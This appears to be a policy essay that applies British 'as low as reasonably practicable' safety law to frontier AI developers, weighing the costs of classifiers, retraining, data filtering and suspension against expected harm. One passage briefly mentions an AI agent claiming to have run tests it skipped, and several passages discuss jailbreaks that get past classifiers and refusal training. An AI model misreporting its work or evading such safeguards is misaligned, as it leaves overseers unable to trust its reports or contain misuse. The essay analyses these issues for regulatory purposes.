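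The cost and the harm must also be measured for the same unit. ORR, the British rail regulator, says that a duty-holder must judge whether a precaution's cost is disproportionate for each activity, not from the total cost of fitting it to every similar piece of equipment. A developer with ten snapshots in service should therefore compare the cost of one probe with the harm expected from one snapshot. It can't add up the cost of ten probes and call the total excessive, as the Coal Board tried to do with its roads.

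### Probabilities that nobody can check

The $300 million is the least reliable input. It could represent a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe valued at $3 trillion, or slightly more than a million deaths at £2 million each. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the ratio for retraining falls from 33 to 3.3 and the developer has to retrain, while at 1 in 100,000 the ratio rises to 333. Such an event has never happened, and no test of a model can distinguish between these three probabilities.

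*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis of a strict decision rule. It recommends using them mainly to help decide which dangerous capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. It also warns that a limit on estimated risk gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. A ratio creates the same incentive, because a developer that halves its estimate of $h$ makes the cost of every measure look twice as disproportionate.

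HSE handles uncertainty with a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a ratio less than three times the disproportion factor is not compelling evidence that a measure is impracticable, unless the duty-holder has already used the extreme value. In the example, the ratio of 33 is 3.3 times the disproportion factor of 10, but the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. Since a duty-holder has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable, the developer hasn't made its case against retraining, which would require a ratio above 100.

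This caution has no natural limit when applied to extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's S-1 acknowledges its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At £2 million a life, the death of everyone alive comes to about £16 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million annual chance is an expected loss of £16 billion a year. A safeguard that removed 1% of that risk would be worth £160 million a year, though nobody could measure whether it had. What a developer has to buy therefore depends on its estimate of the chance, ranging from nothing if the estimate is zero to nearly everything if it is one in a million.

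The method is much more useful for cheap measures. With a factor of 10, the $10 million classifier is required if expected harm is at least $1.1 million a year, so the $300 million estimate of that harm could be 270 times too high without changing the answer. The margin is about twelvefold for the version with 23% overhead. Retraining with the classifier in place has no margin, so a developer or regulator that uses the ratio to decide on retraining is relying on the guess about probability.

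HSE's list of benefits covers deaths, injuries, illness, environmental damage and the cost of emergency measures such as evacuation, but not money stolen by hackers, which would be the main loss in many cyberattacks. An assessor applying the method to AI would have to add financial losses, and the ratio would depend on how they were added.

### Who pays for false positives

HSE tells inspectors to count only the duty-holder's costs and exclude costs to the public. If a classifier blocks a virologist's work and she loses an afternoon, the lost time adds nothing to $C$ unless she cancels her subscription. The same applies to an insurer that spends a month retesting its letter-sorting software after being forced to change model snapshots.

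Counting only the developer's costs could leave out as much as it includes. If 20,000 researchers each lost five hours a year to a classifier's false positives, and their time was worth $80 an hour, they would lose $8 million a year, nearly as much as the classifier costs the developer. Counting only the owner's costs makes sense for a factory, where the owner pays for the precaution and the neighbours benefit, but in a chat service honest users bear part of the cost. Leaving out their share makes strict classifiers and forced migrations look cheaper than they are.

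Some of the burden on users can still be counted as a reduction in the safeguard's benefits. When a safeguard stops an engineer from finding a flaw in his own product, a criminal may later exploit that flaw, so the safeguard removes less harm than its designers expect. An assessor can lower $f$ to reflect this. For the rest of the burden, the fairest solution is probably to estimate users' losses separately and use them to choose between safeguards that remove similar amounts of risk. The developer should not use these losses as an excuse to fit no safeguard.

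### Lost revenue and lost lead

Under HSE's rules, a duty-holder can count lost income as sacrifice, but not production that it only postpones. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform can still be produced later, so the operator can claim little more than interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs.

A model differs from the platform under HSE's rule, which depends on whether the plant's life runs in operating time or calendar time. A frontier model's life runs in calendar time because rivals keep releasing better ones. Sevilla and colleagues found that competition had made GPT-5's four-month tenure too short to recover OpenAI's development spending, and a month's delay would have taken up about a quarter of that tenure. A developer can therefore fairly count some lost revenue if it deducts the income its older models earn in the meantime and the serving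 costs it avoids.

In 2026, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This weakens any claim that a frontier developer can't bear a month's delay, though one company's decision doesn't establish what delay is reasonable.

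An assessor should not count lost income as a cost of a safeguard if that income comes from the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. Otherwise, the services with the most abuse would have the strongest case for not stopping it. HSE's checklist doesn't address this. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, though some of them may have broken only the commercial terms.

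A company's lead over its competitors is harder to classify. HSE mentions market share, customer base, reputation and share price as things a company stands to lose after a major accident, but doesn't require duty-holders to consider them. According to an industry response to HSE's checklist, hosted by UKOPA (2025), these losses can be the dominant factor in an analysis. Such losses would count in favour of a safeguard, since it makes the accident less likely.

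A developer may argue the opposite, that it would lose its lead if it stopped to retrain. It can count the income it expects to lose over a stated period, but a general claim about losing the race has no upper limit and would justify rejecting any safeguard. Some developers would add that a less careful rival might take the lead and increase the danger to everyone. This claim about risk belongs in the estimate of harm removed, and the developer would need evidence of how many users would move and how much less safe the rival is. HSE's method has no rule for crediting such an effect, and accepting the claim freely would let every developer cite the others as its reason for doing less.

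### Whether safeguards fail together

The example assumed that retraining halves the remaining harm whether or not a classifier is running. But the harm left after a classifier comes from attacks that got past it, and a request disguised well enough to do that may also get past the model's refusal training. If retraining removed only 10% of the remaining $30 million, it would save $3 million and the ratio would be 167.

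The dependence can also run the other way. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that classifiers and monitoring may be circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled. While a classifier is switched off, only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and if someone steals the weights, the classifier gives no protection. If most of the remaining harm came from cases like these, training the model on filtered data might remove 90% of it. The ratio would then be about 18, which is still above 10, but the difference is well within the uncertainty in the probabilities.

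Developers therefore need to know both the total remaining harm and which failures cause it. The evidence so far covers only particular pairs of safeguards, such as a probe with a text classifier, or data filtering with circuit breaking. A developer could measure the overlap by collecting the attacks that beat its classifier and trying them, with the classifier off, on the old weights and on the proposed new ones. The share of attacks that work on the old weights but fail on the new ones would give a value of $f$ for jailbreaks. The developer would have to estimate theft and outages separately.

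## What a continuing duty can require of a developer

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, published *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* in October 2025 as a guide for inspectors. The guide treats the duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) as ongoing, because a change in circumstances can alter both the risk and the adequacy of the controls. An AI developer under such a duty would have to repeat its comparison of cost and harm whenever it learned something new, and the result would depend partly on how soon each safeguard could be ready.

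### The first days

Suppose a developer learns that a jailbreak gets its main model to explain how to make a poison. The same day, it can block the accounts that used the jailbreak, edit the system prompt, send every chemistry question to an older model, or suspend the main model. None of these needs new training. The cost is mostly lost business, and broader restrictions lose more.

The developer expects to have a new classifier by Thursday, but it would have to send chemistry questions to the older model for the three days until then, since this would annoy some customers but lose little revenue. ONR generally rejects the argument that a danger is acceptable merely because it will be brief. It advises inspectors that a simple measure can sometimes reduce the risk early while the duty-holder prepares a more complete one.

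Suspension is harder to justify. In a hypothetical case, a model that earns $5 billion a year would lose about $41 million over a three-day suspension. If its expected harm is $300 million a year, the suspension prevents at most $2.5 million of harm. A developer required to accept costs of up to ten times the benefit could therefore keep the model running with tighter limits. If a jailbreak makes the harm ten times as likely, the suspension prevents about $25 million of harm and becomes compulsory. In the first hours, nobody knows which estimate is right. It is safer to restrict too much and loosen the limits after a day's investigation, because the developer can refund customers but can't take back a dangerous recipe the model has already given out.

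A developer's options when a dangerous jailbreak appears depend on what it prepared earlier. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't check its users' nationality in time. ONR expects duty-holders to consider all the foreseeable risks under their control, and a dangerous jailbreak is foreseeable. A developer with no list of critical customers and no fallback model has skipped inexpensive precautions, so it would struggle to justify doing nothing on the grounds that a total shutdown would be disruptive.

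### The following weeks

Within weeks, the developer can add a classifier trained on the jailbreak and train the model to refuse the requests. Anthropic needed less than three weeks for its new Fable 5 classifier, and OpenAI released its repaired GPT-5 seven weeks after the version it replaced. The classifier costs so little that the developer could hardly refuse to add it. A short training run to repair the model will often pass the cost test too, and the repair still protects users when the classifier is switched off.

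Either measure can create new risks. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, gives the example of adding an isolation valve to an undersea oil pipeline already in use. The valve may protect the crew on the platform, but installing it endangers the divers.

HSE's rule for a safeguard that creates a new risk depends on whether that risk comes from the same hazard. If a classifier keeps a hospital doctor from finding out how to treat nerve-agent poisoning, the hazard is the same, and the developer has to subtract that harm from the classifier's benefit. If a repair run teaches the model to refuse questions about poisons but makes it worse at answering people who are suicidal, the hazard is different, and the developer has to reduce the new risk separately, as far as is reasonably practicable. If the remaining risk is greater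 than the one the repair was meant to reduce, the developer shouldn't release the repair.

### The next pretraining run

Data filtering has to wait for the next model. The design stage offers the most scope for reducing risk, according to HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which covers the design of industrial plant. HSE suggests that the duty-holder start with the safest practicable design and move to the next safest only after showing that each one rejected isn't reasonably practicable.

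A developer deciding which subjects to filter out could start with the safest option, which is to remove everything on dangerous pathogens, weapons chemistry and hacking. It would probably have to rule out removing hacking, because the model would lose most of its value to programmers. It would then consider a filter for pathogens and weapons chemistry, and after that perhaps one limited to laboratory methods for particular viruses. This order stops a developer from considering only the narrowest filter and approving it because it does little to reduce the model's usefulness.

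HSE also prefers eliminating a hazard to controlling it. Oil & Gas UK ranks elimination first, then prevention, then detection and control, and prefers the higher-ranked measure even when two measures reduce the risk equally. A filter comes closer to elimination than a classifier, which detects and controls, so the filter gets some priority. But that priority shouldn't count for much until someone shows that filtering works on a frontier model.

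Most new models reuse much of the previous model's training data and methods. Similarly, when a company builds several reactors to one design, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets it use the last plant as a template without reopening old safety arguments, provided that the overall risk is low, the timescale is reasonable and the company applies what it has learned since. By the same reasoning, a developer could reuse its old training data without a fresh justification only if the deployed model had given it no reason for concern, such as a year of jailbreaks about poisons.

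### Whether an interim measure is enough

The usual objection to adding classifiers first is that they will become an excuse for never fixing the model. The objection has some force, because in the earlier invented example, adding a $10 million classifier raised the ratio for a $500 million retraining run from about 3 to 33, which removed the obligation to retrain. Oil & Gas UK describes the same effect, in which a simple, cheap option makes a better and more expensive one look unnecessary. It suggests that the decision may then consider other factors, such as how certain the duty-holder is about each measure and where each stands in the ranking.

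A well-tested classifier can satisfy the duty for a model already in service. If retraining would prevent very little further harm at great cost, it is a poor use of money, even if the weights remain unsatisfactory. But this conclusion holds only while the classifier works, so the developer has to reconsider retraining if a new jailbreak gets past it. The conclusion also doesn't apply to the next model, for which the developer pays only the extra cost of filtering or better refusal training.

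The excuse doesn't apply when the fault is in the model's own conduct. A classifier that screens for poisons won't stop an agent from claiming to have run tests it skipped, so from the start the developer has to consider further training.

Some developers will argue that a model isn't worth repairing because it will soon be retired. ONR accepts a version of this argument for old nuclear facilities only if the remaining life is short compared with the design life, the risk stays below ONR's upper limit, and the operator keeps monitoring the plant and updates its analysis with current data. The end date must also be irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. For a language model, the equivalent period would be months. OpenAI could make this argument for the GPT-5 snapshot that shuts down on 11 December 2026, but not yet for GPT-5.5 in the API, which had no retirement date in mid-November.

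### Costs that the developer created

A developer may say that a repair is too expensive when its own earlier decisions made it so. It might have skipped filtering to save a few weeks, promised customers six months' notice before retiring a model, or kept ten snapshots in service that each need a separate probe. HSE's guidance allows for the extra cost of retrofitting but doesn't say whether this applies when the owner could have avoided that cost.

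There is a good argument for counting the cost of retraining even if the developer was careless two years ago. HSE starts the comparison from the present situation, and a $500 million training run uses the same chips and electricity either way. Making the developer spend that much to prevent $15 million of harm would punish it without protecting many people.

But if the cost of a repair always counted in full, developers would have a reason to build carelessly. A company that left out a cheap filter would escape the expensive repair, while a more careful competitor would have paid for the filter. That would be as unfair as excusing a company because it couldn't afford a measure, which HSE refuses to do.

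The solution is to judge each decision as of the date it was made. If filtering would have added only a few per cent to a pretraining run, and the developer already knew that its models were becoming dangerous in biology, leaving the filter out may have been a breach when the run began. That breach doesn't make retraining worthwhile today, but the developer shouldn't benefit from the omission. An assessor could therefore fairly demand stricter classifiers and an earlier retirement date than for a model whose developer had done everything reasonable at the time. The developer's knowledge matters, as Courtaulds' did in the deafness litigation. A company that finalised its training data before *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025 has a better excuse than one that did so a year later.

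Some costs that a developer creates for itself should not count in its favor. A developer writes its own promise to give notice, and can include an exception for safety, as OpenAI's terms do. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, points out that an early version of Anthropic's safety policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and that a later version left this out. (The paper is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to end in disaster unless development stops.) A developer that commits all its income in advance makes any pause harder to afford, but under HSE's rule on affordability that difficulty wouldn't count.

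### Good practice as a rising floor

Most duty-holders rely on good practice instead of calculating ratios. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. A company that applies the relevant standard can usually skip the calculation, and HSE doesn't normally accept less protection than current good practice gives. HSE also doesn't let duty-holders use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice, unless they show unequivocally that their alternative is at least as effective.

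This minimum rises over time. When a standard improves, HSE expects the owner of an existing plant to check whether the plant can meet it. If full compliance isn't reasonably practicable, a partial solution may be. For instance, a developer that can't justify building a probe for an old snapshot could still screen the snapshot's traffic with a text classifier.

HSE distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond the legal minimum. But it says that when some companies achieve a higher standard, inspectors may reasonably ask the others whether that standard has, in effect, become good practice. Anthropic and OpenAI both screen conversations with their most capable hosted models for help with biological weapons. A third company offering a model with similar abilities would have trouble explaining why it couldn't do the same.

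For most other safeguards, the minimum standard is hard to identify. ONR ranks sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court, from codes of practice approved by a regulator, through regulators' guidance and industry standards, to unwritten custom. Frontier AI has few sources from the top of that list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some of its emerging safety practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. A developer that follows industry practice therefore has only weak evidence that it has done enough.

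Secrecy also keeps the minimum standard low. HSE recognises a practice only if someone can specify it clearly, in writing or as a well-defined custom. The companies that say they filter their pretraining data haven't described their filters precisely enough for an inspector to hold another company to the same standard.

A duty to retrofit could make this secrecy worse. If publishing a cheap new safeguard obliges everyone to install it, the company that invented it may prefer to say nothing. But publication also obliges competitors, and the inventor has the least left to spend because it already uses the method. When Anthropic reported that its newest classifiers would add only about 1% to compute, it weakened its competitors' excuses for not adding such safeguards more than its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes the related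 point that when one company makes a safety commitment, others find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical.

A developer that invents a safeguard and keeps quiet about it gains only limited protection, because a company has to answer for what it knows. The more serious danger is that it stops researching its own weaknesses, which would put it in the Coal Board's position in court. A grace period would also help, since a new research result shouldn't become compulsory the day it appears. Courts have allowed employers time to respond to a new standard. Knitwear firms had two years to supply ear protection, which would be far too long for a classifier, where two or three months seems enough.

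### Taking a safeguard away

Suppose a developer's classifier for an old model snapshot stops working after a software update. Only a few hundred customers still use the snapshot, which the developer will retire in three months, and the classifier had blocked almost nothing all year. The developer calculates that the repair would cost far more than the harm it would prevent, and leaves the classifier switched off.

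Oil & Gas UK calls this reasoning "reverse ALARP" and rejects it. It argues that because the company once judged the measure worth installing, the measure must be good practice and the company has to restore it. The exception is when the original reason for the measure has gone, for example because the company has eliminated the hazard. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since-withdrawn HSE guidance for its hazardous-installations inspectors, was nearly as strict. It described relaxing controls as exceptional and gave the example of new evidence that a substance is much less toxic than previously thought.

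This strictness is reasonable because a safeguard that works makes the danger look small. If attackers gave up because the classifier stopped them, a year of logs showing few attacks is weak evidence of what would happen without the classifier.

But an AI safeguard isn't necessarily good practice just because a company once installed it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions as a temporary precaution, knowing that most were harmless. Under a strict ban on relaxing controls, it would have had to keep blocking them or prove that the hazard had gone, which would have given other developers a reason to launch with looser rules. HSE's current wording suits this case better because it lets a duty-holder relax its controls when circumstances change, provided that the risk stays as low as reasonably practicable. The developer still has to show how many dangerous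 requests the looser classifier misses, a figure that Anthropic didn't publish.

A developer may drop a restriction on something that open-weight models can already do, just as a control on the less toxic substance may be dropped.

### Harm too large to price

Most projects can do only limited harm. Collman and colleagues argue that even a disastrous bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, whereas nobody knows the upper limit of the harm frontier AI could do. If they are right, comparing a safeguard's cost with the harm it prevents seems the wrong way to decide whether to require it.

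Before applying the cost test, British regulators limit how much risk anyone may be exposed to. Oil & Gas UK gives HSE's suggested upper limits as a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. ONR treats this limit separately from ALARP, so a risk can be unacceptable even if the company has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. If the risk is intolerable, ONR expects the operator to stop unless there is no safer alternative, and no cost-benefit analysis can justify carrying on.

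The limit on individual risk works badly for most AI disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, each person's average risk of dying from it is about 1 in 80 million a year, far below the limit. Even if the disaster happened every year, the risk to each person would be 1 in 8,000, only slightly above the limit. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the chance of a single event killing many people, and any limit for AI would have to be a limit on societal risk.

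Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the probability of the event. A probability above 1 in 10,000 a year would exceed HSE's limit, whatever it cost to stop. A lower estimate might not be enough either, because Oil & Gas UK says the margin below the limit must be significantly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate, and estimates of extinction risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A developer whose best guess was 1 in 100,000 a year wouldn't have shown that its work was tolerable.

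Many developers would reject the calculation because the probability of disaster is a guess. For harms of this size, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is unlikely. That approach would suit AI better than a more elaborate ratio, because an inspector could require tested classifiers and isolated workloads without first settling that probability.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the total risk they impose on society, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. They complain that the companies publish no such figure. ALARP can't fully answer this complaint because it is mainly a method for choosing among safeguards. If a business could not exist without a particular design, HSE says it can't reject the design to stop the business, though it expects such cases to be rare.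 It is for governments to decide whether anyone should build a more capable model.

### Once the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every measure described so far. HSE limits the duty to risks that the company can control or whose consequences it can mitigate, so for downloaded copies the duty covers only warnings and perhaps a repaired version that people may choose to install.

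However, the developer chose to publish the weights. This is the extreme case of a self-created cost, because publishing makes most later retrofits impossible. The developer therefore has to weigh the loss of those options before release, when it can still filter the data or keep the model on its own servers. The same applies to its next release, when it will also know how people misused the last one.

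The developer can still add safeguards to copies it hosts. Other companies that host the model can add their own, and by ONR's reasoning each would have a separate duty. ONR doesn't let the owner of one nuclear site count costs that fall on a separately owned neighbouring site, so a developer couldn't refuse to supply a classifier because installing it would be expensive for a cloud company.

### What binds developers now

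Most of the rules that currently apply to frontier developers require them to write down how they manage severe risks and then do what they wrote. None requires them to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Effect on a model already in service |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework with measurable risk tiers | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary, if its risks are no longer acceptable |
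| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Whatever the framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish its safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Mostly what the protocols promise |
| Company framework, without a law behind it | Nothing enforceable | Whatever the company decides, and it can revise the framework |
| ALARP, if it applied | Adopt every measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate | Review the safeguards as knowledge, costs and good practice change |

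The European code is the closest to a continuing duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the code's measure on risk tiers, which signatories must define in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be a level that the model hasn't yet reached, so a developer has to define in advance what would count as a higher risk.

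SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must cover how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, because these are easier to comply with than precise ones.

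Vague frameworks are common. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score, and the choice of weights involved judgement. But the frameworks' wording supports the general finding. For instance, xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize". Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let the whole industry relax its standards together.

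All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployed models. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These counts date from December 2025, and companies can revise their policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards.

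The frameworks also differ from ALARP in when they require action. Most require stronger safeguards only when a model crosses a set threshold, and the developer owes nothing more once those safeguards are in place. ALARP requires a cheap and effective measure at any level of risk, so a developer could not ignore a new classifier that cost almost nothing just because its model was one tier below the threshold. However, an outsider can check a threshold that the developer fixed in advance much more easily than a claim about gross disproportion.

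### Whether British law could reach a developer

ONR notes that the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 bind every employer in Great Britain on all matters of health and safety, and that they protect other people as well as employees. They therefore apply to a frontier developer with staff in London. HSE records that in 1993 the Court of Appeal read "risk" in the Act as the possibility of danger, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to wait until somebody had used a model to make a poison. A developer that had measured its model's ability to help with poisons and published the results could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable.

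There are still serious obstacles. Much of the work on a model, from training to serving, may happen in another country. The Act covers health, safety and welfare, so it wouldn't apply to a model that helped thieves empty bank accounts. A court would also have to accept that the way a developer runs its chat service creates a risk, even though it is a criminal who uses the answer to injure someone.

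Another part of the Act puts duties on those who design, make, import or supply "any article for use at work". Parliament had machines in mind, and a model that controls a factory robot might count as part of such an article, but the word does not fit an online service well.

A continuing duty is more likely to come through employers who use AI. A hospital that relies on a model to summarise patients' notes has its own duty to the patients, and it can't meet that duty without knowing how the model's safeguards change. Its contract could specify how soon the developer must install a new classifier, how much warning the developer will give before replacing the weights, and what happens to the service if the developer has to suspend the model.
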